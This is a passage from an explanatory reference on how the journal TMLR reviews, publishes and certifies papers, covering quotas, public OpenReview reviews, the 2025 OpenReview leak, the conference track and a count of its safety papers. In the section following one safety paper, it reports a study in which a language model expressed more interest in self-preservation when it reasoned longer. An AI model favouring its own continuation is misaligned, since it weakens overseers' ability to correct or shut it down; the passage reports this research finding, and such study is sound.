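|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |

The quota matters more to people who work alone, since few researchers write six papers a year with four coauthors and send them all to TMLR. A resubmission counts as a new submission, so a solo author who submits a paper and resubmits it after rejection has used the whole year's quota. Becoming a reviewer would allow two more submissions. The quota can also limit a team if one member, such as a supervisor with many students, has already used up theirs.

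Shah warns that the formula fully removes the incentive to add names only when *p* is 1. He uses a model in which the lead author of a nine-author paper gets about 35% of the credit. Two solo papers would then earn 2 units of credit a year, while nine papers with eight extra names on each would earn the lead author about 3.2. TMLR's settings therefore leave some reason to cheat. However, the added people would all use up their own quotas, and TMLR requires every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution. It also threatens lifetime bans for people who evade the quotas.

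### AI reviews and author interviews

In July 2026, TMLR began an experiment in which every submission gets one AI-generated review in addition to the usual human ones. The AI review covers only soundness. It could help an editor find a mistake that the three human reviewers missed, but each paper still needs the same number of human reviewers.

Jessica thinks that AI can reasonably flag plagiarism, invented citations or missing code. She is more doubtful about using it to judge scientific quality by signs such as statistical significance or robustness checks, because researchers would start writing papers to show those signs. A review of soundness could easily end up judging quality this way. She asks venues to state what they assume they can learn from each check, not to avoid AI review altogether.

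Shah tried another approach in August, while he was the editor-in-chief on duty. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet, reports that he picked ten papers headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk. One group withdrew its paper, one author was too busy and another missed the meeting. For the other seven papers, he met the authors and asked about the problem they had studied, their notation, their results and more technical points. For three of these papers, the authors could not answer the basic questions. TMLR rejected all ten papers. Shah chose papers that already looked weak, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is among submissions in general.

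In *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026), published on December 1, TMLR's editors-in-chief announced that the journal plans to use automated interviews regularly from January 2027. Some authors will have to take one before their paper can go to reviewers. This adds a step for them, but it could shorten the wait for everyone else if it stops papers that no author can defend from reaching reviewers.

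Starting at the same time, authors will have to explain how each paper fits into their broader research plans, and TMLR will expect projects to be "much more ambitious than one or two years ago", since AI lets people do more with the same effort. It will also relax its anonymity requirement for authors to allow public demonstrations and working systems. The call for ambition is hard to reconcile with acceptance criteria under which a modest contribution is enough, so the outcome for small, careful studies may depend on how editors apply it.

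### What authors gain from rolling review

Rolling review saves the most time for people who finish a paper just after a conference deadline. A researcher who misses the NeurIPS deadline by a day has to wait a year for the next one. If she submits to TMLR instead and review takes the median 97 days, she will have a decision more than eight months before the next NeurIPS deadline.

A rejection from TMLR delays a paper less than a rejection from a conference. An author can resubmit a revised version when it is ready, if the submission quota allows, and the same action editor can ask the same reviewers to check whether it fixes the problems they found. A paper resubmitted to another conference would probably get different reviewers.

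Authors have more time to respond to criticism during review than they would at a conference. If a reviewer asks for an experiment that takes three weeks, the action editor can agree to wait for it. A conference can rarely do that for one paper because it has to make thousands of decisions by the same date.

However, TMLR doesn't guarantee a decision date, whereas conferences announce theirs in advance. This matters to authors who need an accepted paper for a job or grant application. Robertson suggests that TMLR publish typical waiting times so that authors can plan. By his figures, an author whose third review has just arrived has about a 75% chance of a decision within eight weeks and a 90% chance within ten and a half.

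## What do public reviews add, and what do they cost?

TMLR posts every paper it sends for review, along with the reviews, the authors' replies and the decision. Readers can see what reviewers doubted about a paper and how the authors responded. But rejected papers stay online, and drafts become public before any reviewer has checked them for dangerous details.

### What becomes public, and when

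A submission stays private until the action editor confirms that it is suitable for review, normally within two weeks. It then appears on OpenReview without the authors' names. TMLR announces submitted papers as well as accepted ones. Cho and colleagues list a separate X account for submissions, which had about 2,200 followers in late 2024.

While a paper is under review, anyone with an OpenReview account can comment on it under their own name, and the action editor can ask the authors to respond. TMLR publishes the official reviews together once the last one arrives, without the reviewers' names. After that, the public can follow the discussion as it happens. But reviewers and the action editor can also talk privately at this stage, so an editor may be persuaded by an argument that readers never see.

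Desk-rejected papers never become public. OpenReview intends to keep all the others online indefinitely, including those that TMLR rejects or the authors withdraw. Authors who withdraw a paper have to give a reason, and OpenReview marks the paper as withdrawn. Rejected and withdrawn papers stay anonymous unless the authors add their names.

Given TMLR's rejection rate, a public rejection is a real possibility. Anonymity gives little protection to authors who have posted a preprint under the same title, because anyone who searches for the title can find both versions. When the founders of Alignment, a new journal for AI alignment research, planned to announce their own submissions, they worried that public rejection might deter authors from fields where open review is unusual. But they pointed out that several successful machine learning conferences already make rejections public, and that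 people often assume a published paper was turned down somewhere more prestigious.

### Corrections and retractions

TMLR treats the published version of a paper as final. Authors who want to change it must ask the editors-in-chief, describe the change and explain why they didn't make it before publication. The editors-in-chief can ask the paper's action editor whether the change is correct, or whether it calls for a retraction or a separate paper.

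Suppose the researcher with the deception test finds, after publication, that a bug in her scoring raised one detection rate from 85% to 92%. Her main claim would probably still hold, so the editors could allow a correction. She would describe it in a "Post-Publication Changes" section at the end of the paper, and the editors-in-chief would post a public comment explaining the change. OpenReview would keep the paper's full revision history visible. If the bug had produced the whole result, a retraction would be more appropriate.

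Authors can request a retraction by submitting a statement, which the editors-in-chief review after contacting all the authors. The editors-in-chief can also retract a paper for plagiarism, unethical research or erroneous findings, even if the error was honest. TMLR leaves retracted papers on OpenReview and marks them as retracted, so people who have cited them can still find out what they claimed.

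### Following one safety paper

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which language models did worse when they wrote out longer reasoning before answering. It also reports that longer reasoning might amplify worrying behavior. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* appeared as a preprint on July 19, 2025, and TMLR published it in December with a Featured Certification, its label for very high-quality work. The preprint has only two versions, and the second, posted 149 days after the first, is the published paper. Its file is about 14% larger, though a few new figures could account for that. The main findings seem to have stayed the same through review, at least in outline. Gema and colleagues described five ways longer reasoning goes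 wrong in their July summary, and the published abstract also lists five.

A comparison like this can show that a paper changed between July and December, but not why. The authors may have added material because a reviewer asked for it or because they had kept working on the problem.

The reasons matter because readers had already found a possible weakness. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong argued that confusion might explain part of the result in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. A confused model may both reason for longer and answer incorrectly, in which case the longer reasoning didn't cause the error. The commenter noted that responses vary in length even with the same reasoning budget. The objection is stronger against comparisons that sort answers by actual length than against comparisons between budgets, because the researchers set the budgets.

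If a journal keeps its reviews confidential, a reader can only check whether the published paper deals with a particular objection. A paper in TMLR links to its review page, so the reader can also check the "Requested changes" part of each review to see whether a reviewer raised it. The authors' replies should show whether they ran a new experiment, narrowed the claim or disagreed, and OpenReview can compare two versions of the manuscript to show what they changed. The action editor's decision shows whether the editor was satisfied.

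### Does openness make reviews better?

TMLR claims, without citing evidence, that open review produces reviews that are "higher-quality and more constructive". The claim is plausible, since reviewers may take more care if they know that strangers will read their reviews. But TMLR's reviewers are anonymous, so a careless review doesn't hurt their public reputation. Their action editor knows who they are and rates every review, but a journal with confidential reviews could do the same.

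TMLR has no confidential reviews to compare with its public ones, so its records can't show whether making reviews public affects their quality. The NeurIPS consistency experiments can't show this either, because they compared two committees working under the same rules. A good test would randomly assign submissions to public or confidential review, then ask people who didn't know which was which to rate the reviews. Researchers would also need to count how many people declined to review in each group, because openness could improve the average review by driving away cautious reviewers.

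The founders of Alignment expect public discussion to make reviews worse. They argue that authors and reviewers become less honest, more combative and more defensive when other people are watching. They also fear that authors could retaliate against reviewers, especially junior ones. Like TMLR, they offer no measurements. They concede that confidentiality lets reviewers do lazy work without consequences and prevents readers from examining a dispute for themselves.

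Anonymity should reduce reviewers' fear of retaliation, but this protection may be getting weaker. The founders point out that once a discussion is public, anyone can use a language model to guess a reviewer's identity from their writing style. Reviewers of safety papers may be especially easy to identify. If only a few dozen people work on a particular interpretability method, a detailed technical objection could considerably narrow down who wrote the review.

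Alignment's founders also complain that public reviews are hard to use because the discussion is unfocused. A reviewer may raise a serious objection on the first page and drop it several replies later, so a reader who stops early will think the paper has a flaw that the authors have already fixed. The founders prefer to publish a short assessment of each accepted paper, written by one of its reviewers. That is probably more useful than three reviews and a long exchange to someone deciding whether to read the paper.

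The full record is better for someone who needs to check a particular claim, such as a developer choosing a safety test or a researcher planning a replication. It also lets outsiders check the journal. Robertson could measure TMLR's delays only because the reviews and decisions were public. These benefits don't depend on whether openness improves the reviews.

### The OpenReview leak of November 2025

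TMLR relies on OpenReview to keep reviewers' names secret. On November 27, 2025, ICLR's organizers learned of a flaw in the site that let outsiders look up the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference's total, and the data were circulating online.

The leak quickly led to abuse. ICLR found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and that one person had named reviewers in comments on 600 papers. The organizers froze the discussion and gave every paper a new area chair. They also restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion began, because the flaw had appeared at that point, about three weeks earlier.

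ICLR later found that reviewers' opinions predicted acceptance about as well as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. This suggests the leak did not distort the conference's decisions overall, but someone may still have influenced the outcome for a few papers.

The leak also affected other venues. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* describes a leak of identities "across many conferences". ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025), based on OpenReview's analysis of its server logs, reports that the effect there was very minor, mainly because reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews. The organizers replaced the chairs of nine papers as a precaution because the leak had exposed their identities.

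It is unclear whether the leak exposed any TMLR reviewers, but it could have, since the journal uses the same site as ICLR and had papers under review at the time. TMLR announced an award four days after ICLR learned of the flaw but posted no notice about the leak. The editors may have found no problem, or may have contacted the people affected privately.

TMLR forbids harassment, retaliation and the publication of personal information to target someone. The editors can ban offenders from the journal or report them to their employers or the police. These penalties may deter authors who want to keep publishing there, but they would do little to stop an anonymous outsider. They also can't restore a reviewer's anonymity once the reviewer has been identified, and TMLR's reviews stay online indefinitely.

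### Papers that could cause harm

TMLR requires a Broader Impact Statement from authors whose work carries a significant risk of harm. The statement should briefly and concretely describe the possible benefits and harms, and discuss how to reduce the harms. Authors who present a new attack on AI systems should also discuss defenses, as is standard in computer security. TMLR's list of possible harms includes security weaknesses, surveillance and deception, all of which safety researchers study.

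The review form has a separate section for ethical concerns. If reviewers find the statement missing or inadequate, the action editor can require the authors to add or revise it before publication. If the editor wants a reviewer with ethics expertise, or suspects that no statement would make the work acceptable, they refer the paper to the editors-in-chief. TMLR reserves the right to reject papers that violate key ethical principles but expects to do so rarely. Its main aim is to help authors improve their papers.

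Most of the review happens after the paper is public. Before then, only the action editor has to check it, and mostly for problems other than harm. If a reviewer later warns that a passage could help an attacker, people may already have downloaded the paper. Withdrawing it doesn't solve the problem, because withdrawn papers stay online. TMLR's ethics guidelines don't offer an embargo or confidential review.

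Many safety papers contain nothing sensitive, and authors who have already posted the same text as a preprint take on little extra risk. The risk is greatest for work such as a study of an unfixed weakness in a widely used model. Its authors could tell the developer and wait for a fix before submitting. They could also leave out the sensitive details, but then reviewers might be unable to verify the main claim, and the authors would have to narrow it to what the remaining evidence supports. It makes sense to ask the editors-in-chief before uploading anything, which wouldn't compromise double-blind review because they can already see authors' names.

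Submissions to confidential venues can leak too. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) describes a January 2026 attack on that review site, in which someone downloaded about 500 papers submitted to CCS, a major computer security conference. Before submitting to any venue, authors should consider carefully whether to include details that could do serious damage.

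## What do certifications and conference presentations add?

TMLR accepts papers without judging their importance, then gives certifications to those its editors think stand out. Some certifications also let authors present their work at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Certifications and presentations can bring a paper more attention, but there is little evidence on how much they help an author applying for a job or a grant.

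### What each certification means

TMLR automatically considers every accepted paper for certifications, so authors don't apply. The counts below come mostly from Cho and colleagues.

| Certification | What it recognizes | Who decides | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | Exceptional quality and broad significance | All editors-in-chief together | 1 | 2 |
| Featured | Very high quality, with significant and novel contributions | An action editor nominates the paper and at least one editor-in-chief approves | 22 (uncertain) | 33 (uncertain) |
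| Survey | An exceptionally thorough or insightful survey | Same as Featured | 14 | 28 |
| Reproducibility | A study that reproduces published work and adds something of value | Same as Featured | 8 | 22 |
| J2C | Work suitable for the joint conference track | TMLR, using answers from the action editor and reviewers | Began in 2025 | Began in 2025 |
| Expert | A paper by one of TMLR's highest-rated reviewers | TMLR, using its list of Expert Reviewers | No figure | No figure |

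TMLR compares a Featured paper to an oral or spotlight at a top conference, where most authors only present a poster but organizers choose some papers for a talk or extra attention. It compares the Outstanding Certification to a best paper award. The editors-in-chief can award it a year or more after publication, when they may know whether other researchers have found the work useful.

TMLR had given only four papers an Outstanding Certification by the end of 2025. The first, in July 2023, went to *A Generalist Agent*, which describes a single model that performs many tasks. One of the two 2024 awards went to HELM, a large evaluation of language models. The 2025 award went to *Mantis*, which trains models to work with several images at once.

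The Expert Certification rewards an author's work as a reviewer, so it isn't a judgment of the paper. TMLR has invited its most senior Expert Reviewers to become action editors.

A paper can have more than one certification. In October 2025, TMLR's weekly digest listed *Getting aligned on representational alignment* with both Survey and Expert Certifications. Only the Survey Certification was a judgment of the paper, since the Expert Certification reflected who had written it.

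Some certifications are harder to interpret. In January 2026, TMLR's digest listed Reproducibility and J2C Certifications for *BrowserAgent: Building Web Agents with Human-Inspired Web Browsing Actions*. The Reproducibility Certification is for papers whose main purpose is to reproduce earlier work, but this title suggests a new system. The editors may have had a good reason, but someone collecting replications should check each paper before relying on the certification.

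### How rare is a Featured Certification?

The Featured counts are uncertain because the 2024 annual report seems to give the wrong years. Cho and colleagues write that TMLR awarded 33 Featured Certifications in 2023 and 22 in 2022, but their next sentence compares the Reproducibility and Survey counts for 2024 and 2023. They probably meant 2024 and 2023 for the Featured counts too, and the table lists them under those years.

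The number of papers TMLR published each year is a rough check on the printed years. If those years are right, about 8% of the papers from 2022 and 6% of those from 2023 were Featured. If the counts belong one year later, the shares are 4% for 2023 and 3.6% for 2024. The later years are closer to the figure of about 3% of accepted papers in *Featured Certification Award de TMLR* (2026), from LIG, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble.

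The editors could instead have copied the whole sentence from their 2023 report and forgotten to update it, in which case the printed years would be correct and the 2024 count would be missing. TMLR may also have become stricter over time. Anyone who needs an exact figure can check the 2023 and 2025 reports.

If the 2024 figure is 33, just under 2% of TMLR submissions received a Featured Certification, which makes it about as rare as a talk at a major conference. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* lists 224 oral presentations, about 4% of accepted papers and about 1.1% of all submissions. The two venues receive different papers, so similar rarity doesn't mean similar quality.

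### How TMLR papers reached the main conferences

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML created a joint Journal-to-Conference Track in 2022, when TMLR was five months old. At first, the track was open only to JMLR papers. As Naila Murray explained in *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* (2022), the conferences took the idea from computational linguistics, where authors who publish in the journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* can present their papers at the field's conferences.

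TMLR's first conference arrangement was with ICLR alone. In October 2023, Yue, Chaudhuri and colleagues invited researchers whose TMLR papers had received Featured or Outstanding Certifications to present posters at ICLR 2024 in Vienna (*Authors of TMLR publications with Featured and Outstanding Certifications at ICLR 2024*). They called the arrangement an experiment and hoped it would draw attention to some of TMLR's most exciting work.

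ICLR considered a wider range of papers the following year. In *Extended partnership pilot with TMLR for ICLR 2025* (2024), the organizers explained that they had been asking each submission's action editor whether the paper was suitable for ICLR. They planned to combine the answers with reviews, reviewers' scores and existing certifications, and to invite about 100 papers. Cho and colleagues report that 75 were selected, about 5% of the papers TMLR published in 2023 and 2024.

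TMLR joined the three-conference track on October 21, 2025, and introduced the J2C Certification the same day. Authors could then choose among the three conferences, and the certification publicly labeled papers as suitable for them. No TMLR papers appeared in the journal track at NeurIPS that December. *Bridging Journals and the NeurIPS Community* (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 34 posters in that track, 14 from JMLR and 20 from the *Annals of Statistics*.

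Smaller conferences have also hosted TMLR papers. When TMLR launched, Hadsell and colleagues suggested that it could create certifications with workshops and small conferences. By 2024 it had partnered with meetings on lifelong learning, automated machine learning, graphs and reinforcement learning, and with a reproducibility challenge. TMLR gives papers presented through these partnerships an Event Certification, which is separate from the six labels in the table.

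### The current rules

Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray set out the rules for the joint track in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*. To be eligible, a TMLR paper must have a J2C, Featured or Outstanding Certification. It can't contain contributions that the same authors have already published at a conference, and they can present it through the track only once. TMLR already bans expanded conference papers, so the rule on earlier publication matters mainly to JMLR authors.

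A paper remains eligible for the track until the end of the year after it was published. In 2026, the track accepts papers published since January 1, 2025, and the cutoff moves forward a year each January. A paper published in early January therefore has nearly two years and six conference deadlines, while one published in late December has just over one year and three deadlines. An author about to publish in December might prefer to wait a few weeks.

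Each conference offered 150 places in 2026, shared between JMLR and TMLR. The deadlines for requests were January 25 for ICLR, May 3 for ICML and September 26 for NeurIPS. The conferences accept every eligible request until the places run out, and they don't extend the deadlines.

The conferences don't review the papers again or ask authors to reformat them. Authors usually present a poster, and the paper doesn't appear in the conference proceedings. It remains a TMLR publication, so an author who presents it at ICML should not list it as an ICML paper.

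### Taking one paper to ICML

Suppose the researcher with the deception test misses ICML's 2027 submission deadline of January 22 and submits to TMLR on February 1 instead. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives that deadline and lists the conference for July 31 to August 6 in Rio de Janeiro.

If everyone meets TMLR's deadlines, she gets a decision by April 5. The action editor accepts the paper, and TMLR gives it a J2C Certification. She uploads the final version, which the editor approves on April 19, and it appears on OpenReview that day. The track counts that day as the publication date, so an acceptance email alone would not make her paper eligible.

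Engelhardt and colleagues list request deadlines only for 2026. If ICML keeps the same date in 2027, she has until May 3 to ask for a place. If places remain, she can present in Rio even though she missed ICML's own deadline by ten days.

At TMLR's median pace for 2024, she would get her decision on May 9 and miss the request deadline. She could then try for NeurIPS, whose deadline would be September 26 if it also stays the same. Because TMLR would have published her paper in 2027, she could still apply to any of the three conferences in 2028.

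Her response to the reviewers may affect whether she gets the J2C Certification. If she narrowed her claim to instructed deception in two models from one developer, the action editor could accept the paper but think it too limited for a major conference. Testing more models would take longer but might make the paper more suitable for one.

An author choosing TMLR can't be sure her paper will get the certification. Without it, she can't use the joint track, and she can't submit the published paper to a conference because TMLR is archival. She could still make a video for the TMLR Infinite Conference, a website that collects talks about the journal's papers, but she would miss the conversations she might have had at a poster.

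### How many authors used the track in 2026?

The available figures don't show how many TMLR papers were presented at the main conferences in 2026. ICLR's fact sheet lists 58 "JMLR Posters", but it's unclear whether these include TMLR papers. They might, since the two journals share a track and NeurIPS had only 14 JMLR posters a few months earlier.

If the 58 posters cover the whole track, ICLR filled only about 39% of its 150 places and hosted fewer TMLR papers than the 75 selected for ICLR 2025. This could be because authors now have to request a place, and some may have preferred to wait for ICML or NeurIPS. If the 58 are all from JMLR, the number of TMLR posters is unknown.

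### Do certifications bring back judgments of significance?

One objection to certifications is that they bring back the judgments TMLR removed from its acceptance decisions. TMLR's definition of a Featured paper requires contributions that are "significant" and "novel", two words that TMLR deliberately left out of its acceptance criteria.

Certification decisions are probably inconsistent. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggested that greater selectivity makes decisions more arbitrary, and Featured Certifications are much more selective than NeurIPS acceptance. A paper also needs its action editor to nominate it.

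The action editor who nominates a paper for a Featured Certification may have few papers to compare it with. An editor who handles TMLR's default limit of 12 submissions a year would accept about six at the 2024 acceptance rate. If 3.6% of accepted papers deserve the certification, that editor would see one about every four or five years. The editors-in-chief see nominations from across the journal, so they can reject a paper that doesn't meet the usual standard. But they may never notice a strong paper that its editor failed to nominate.

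Authors also have less protection in certification decisions than in acceptance decisions. A rejected author gets at least three reviews and a decision that responds to them. TMLR's editorial policies don't require an editor to explain why an accepted paper received no certification, and they don't describe a way to appeal. For the J2C Certification, the only question in the policies is whether the work would be "appropriate" for the track, and they don't specify how appropriate it must be or how TMLR combines the answers.

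The main reply is that these judgments no longer decide whether a paper gets published. If an editor undervalues a careful negative result, other researchers can still read and cite it. At a conference, the same mistake could get the paper rejected and force its authors to start again elsewhere. Separating the decisions also helps readers, who know that even an uncertified paper has passed a check of its evidence.

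This is a good defense of the Featured and Outstanding Certifications, but a weaker one for J2C. The J2C label can determine whether an author gets to present at a major conference, and the author can't submit the paper to one after TMLR publishes it. A senior researcher with a secure job may not care. If a student hoped to meet future collaborators at ICML and her paper doesn't get the label, she loses much of what she would have lost if a conference had rejected it, although she still has a publication.

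TMLR could reduce the problem by publishing its standard for J2C and asking editors to give a short reason when they decline to award it. It might also have room to award the label more often, if ICLR really filled only 39% of its places in 2026.

### How do employers and researchers rate TMLR?

No survey or experiment seems to have compared how hiring committees treat TMLR papers and conference papers. Claims that a TMLR paper is worth as much as a NeurIPS paper, or much less, are therefore opinions, as are TMLR's own comparisons of its certifications to conference awards. The existing evidence is indirect and mostly concerns how institutions treat the journal's best papers.

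Some institutions treat the top certifications as prizes. LIG announced a Featured Certification as an award after one of its doctoral students contributed to a paper on explaining image classifiers. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's research portal classifies being one of TMLR's *Outstanding Paper Award Finalists* as a "Best Paper Award and Prize". Universities and laboratories like to publicize their successes, so these pages are weak evidence of how a hiring committee would regard the honors, and even weaker evidence of how it would regard ordinary TMLR papers.

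The conferences seem to regard JMLR more highly than TMLR. The joint track considers any JMLR paper that meets its rules on dates and earlier publication, but a TMLR paper also needs a certification. AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, accepts papers from JMLR and four statistics journals in its 2026 journal track, but none from TMLR. Both policies could have reasons other than prestige. TMLR publishes far more papers than JMLR and doesn't select them for significance, so the three conferences needed some way to choose among them. AISTATS may prefer journals closer to statistics.

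There is better evidence that established researchers are willing to publish in TMLR. In 2024, the journal recruited many of its new action editors from researchers who had overseen reviewers at NeurIPS and had already published in TMLR. They knew the conferences well and still sent some of their work to the journal. However, they may have sent their strongest papers elsewhere, and senior researchers need prestigious publications less than students do.

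TMLR's criteria could also hurt its reputation. Authors who expect a conference to reject their paper as unimportant have a good reason to try TMLR, so its average submission may be less ambitious. If employers believe this, they may discount even an excellent uncertified paper. A certification could help change their minds, but only if they know what it means. In late 2024, TMLR's X account for certified papers had only about 400 followers, while its account for all published papers had about 3,700.

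Formal recognition is easier to check, because an applicant can ask the employer before choosing where to submit. TMLR's Scopus listing helps at institutions that require one, but an employer that counts only papers in the proceedings of particular conferences would exclude a TMLR paper, even if its author had presented it at one of those conferences.

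## How much safety research does TMLR publish?

About one TMLR paper in nine is on alignment, interpretability or safety evaluation, judging by 88 papers from 2025 and early 2026. Only about one in thirty is on the safety of general-purpose language models. TMLR now publishes so many papers that these shares would still come to roughly 160 and 50 a year.

### Total output

ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025*, an online list of the journal's papers for that year, has 1,432 entries. That is 58% more than for 2024 and about two and a half times as many as for 2023.

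| Year | Papers published |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about 277 |
| 2023 | 550 |
| 2024 | about 908 |
| 2025 | 1,432 |

The 2022 figure is the total of 1,735 that Cho and colleagues gave in December 2024, minus the figures for 2023 and 2024. Their data stop in the middle of that month, so the 2024 figure is probably a little low. TMLR had published nearly 3,200 papers by the end of 2025.

Cho and colleagues report on delays, decisions and certifications but not on topics, and nobody else seems to have published a count of TMLR papers by topic. The count below was made for this reference from the email digests in which TMLR lists newly accepted papers with their abstracts.

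### How the count works

The sample is TMLR's weekly digests for March 23, 2025, July 6, 2025 and January 11, 2026, and its daily digest for November 14, 2025. Together they list 88 accepted papers. The dates span ten months but are not a random selection.

The main count covers papers on alignment, interpretability, or the evaluation of AI systems' risks and reliability. The narrow count keeps only those about general-purpose language models, as a rough stand-in for research on frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. The broad count adds four related subjects to the main count: robustness to attacks and noise, privacy, fairness, and unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

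| Subject | Papers | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 2 | Training language models on preferences over whole conversations; specifying and verifying what robots should do |
| Interpretability | 5 | Neurons in an image classifier; concept-based models; an interpretable image classifier; the internal representations of transformers; computation in recurrent networks |
| Evaluation | 3 | Medical question answering; confidence in multilingual question answering; language models' failures at symbolic reasoning |
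| Robustness and security (broad count only) | 7 | Attacks on image classifiers, facial recognition, image generators and databases, and defenses against attacks and noise |
| Fairness (broad count only) | 5 | Bias in classifiers, language models, models for tabular data and network algorithms |
| Privacy (broad count only) | 1 | Training on data held by several parties without sharing it |
| Unlearning (broad count only) | 1 | Removing one party's data from a jointly trained model |

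A paper counts only if its main result concerns one of these subjects. Mentioning safety as a motivation, as many abstracts do, isn't enough. Two papers in the January digest, for example, don't count. One presents a system that describes road scenes in changing weather, in the hope of making self-driving cars safer, but its contribution is a better scene-description model. The other is a survey of optimization methods that names the control of superintelligent systems as a future direction.

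The count also excludes papers that use AI to protect something else, such as one that detects attacks on computer networks and one that moderates harmful memes. It excludes papers that only measure a skill, too. One benchmark in the January digest tests whether language models can produce correctly formatted files, which has little bearing on their risks. Studies of how dependably a system works count as evaluation, while new attacks and defenses count as robustness.

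Including three of the ten papers in the main count is debatable. The survey on robots covers ways of specifying a goal, training a robot to pursue it and checking that it does, which fits the definition of alignment, but many alignment researchers would call it robotics. The paper on recurrent networks identifies the computations the networks perform, partly to make them more efficient to run. The paper on symbolic reasoning is as much about ability as about reliability. Dropping all three would leave seven papers, or 8%.

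### Results

| Digest | Accepted papers | Narrow count | Main count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 23, 2025 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| July 6, 2025 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| November 14, 2025 (daily) | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| January 11, 2026 | 37 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| Share of accepted papers | | 3.4% | 11.4% | 27.3% |
| 95% Wilson interval | | 1.2% to 9.5% | 6.3% to 19.7% | 19.1% to 37.4% |
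| Equivalent number of papers in 2025 | 1,432 | 49 (17 to 137) | 163 (90 to 282) | 391 (273 to 535) |

The Wilson interval shows how far the true share could plausibly be from the share in a sample. If *x* of *n* papers qualify, *p* is *x*/*n* and *z* is 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small counts. For three papers out of 88, it gives a lower limit below zero.

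The intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in classification, and no second reader checked the categories. They are valid only if the 88 papers are like a random draw from everything TMLR accepted. The sample also ends before the 2026 surge in submissions, which may have changed the mix of subjects.

A larger count would be easy. TMLR's archive of weekly digests held 168 issues by February 8, 2026. Estimating the main share to within about three percentage points would take around 430 papers, or 16 weeks of digests at the 2025 rate.

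A rough check of ML Anthology's list gives a share close to the figure from the digests. Of its first 152 titles in alphabetical order, 12 (8%) clearly belong in the main count. Four more compare how robust different models are and could also count as evaluation, which would raise the share to 11%. However, a paper's subject isn't always clear from its title, and alphabetical order puts several reproduction studies marked "[Re]" at the top, most of them on safety topics.

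### What kind of safety research is it?

Five of the ten papers in the main count are on interpretability, and at least three of those five mainly study image models. If AI safety means research on advanced language models, only the three papers in the narrow count qualify.

One of the three papers, on alignment, is described below. In *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues test whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of a hundred answers should get about 80 right. The models, which had between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, were poorly calibrated in languages other than English, but adding a small set of cheaply translated examples during training improved their calibration. In the third paper, *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zheng Zhang reports that language models often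 stated a rule correctly and then failed to apply it.

None of the 88 papers is about deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities, or keeping control of a model that works against its developers. The sample is too small to show that TMLR rarely publishes such work, because finding none in 88 is compatible with a true share of up to about 4%, or 60 papers a year. The journal has published some, such as Gema and colleagues' study of longer reasoning. ML Anthology also lists a survey on the honesty of language models and a paper titled *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

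The broad count is more than twice the main one because TMLR publishes a lot of work on robustness and fairness. Some of this work is relevant to frontier models. In *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, for example, Leonardo Cotta and Chris Maddison develop a prompting method that reduces social bias in frontier models without retraining. They argue that outside researchers need such methods because only wealthy companies can train these models. Moving this paper into the narrow count would raise that count to four, or 4.5%.

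The digests announced certifications for nine of the 88 papers, none of which were among the ten in the main count. This is weak evidence of a difference, because nine certifications assigned at random would all go to papers outside the main count about a third of the time. The J2C Certification also did not exist when TMLR accepted the March and July papers.

TMLR has certified safety papers outside the sample. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, by Michael Jerge and David Evans, received Reproducibility and Survey Certifications in June 2025. In April 2026, a paper on safe reinforcement learning by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues received an Expert Certification, which recognizes an author's work as a reviewer.

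### Four safety papers from the digests

**Alignment.** Developers often train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One popular version, direct preference optimization (DPO), assumes that each answer *a* has a hidden score *r*(*a*), and that the probability of people preferring *a* to *b* is

*e*^*r*(*a*) / (*e*^*r*(*a*) + *e*^*r*(*b*))

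This formula, the Bradley-Terry model, can't represent preferences that go in a circle. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, it implies that most prefer A to C, but a real group might prefer C to A. DPO also treats each exchange as a single decision, although people usually talk to a chatbot over several turns.

In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, Wu, Viano and colleagues drop both assumptions. They treat training as a game between two players, each trying to have its responses across a whole conversation preferred to the other's. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the sensible stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, where neither can raise its win rate by changing strategy alone. They prove that their algorithm, Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization, gets within *ε* of an equilibrium after a number of updates at most proportional to 1/*ε*.

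The experiments also test the method on multi-turn conversations and mathematical reasoning. The theorem is about how quickly training converges. The resulting model's safety still depends on whether the preferences used to train it reward safe behavior.

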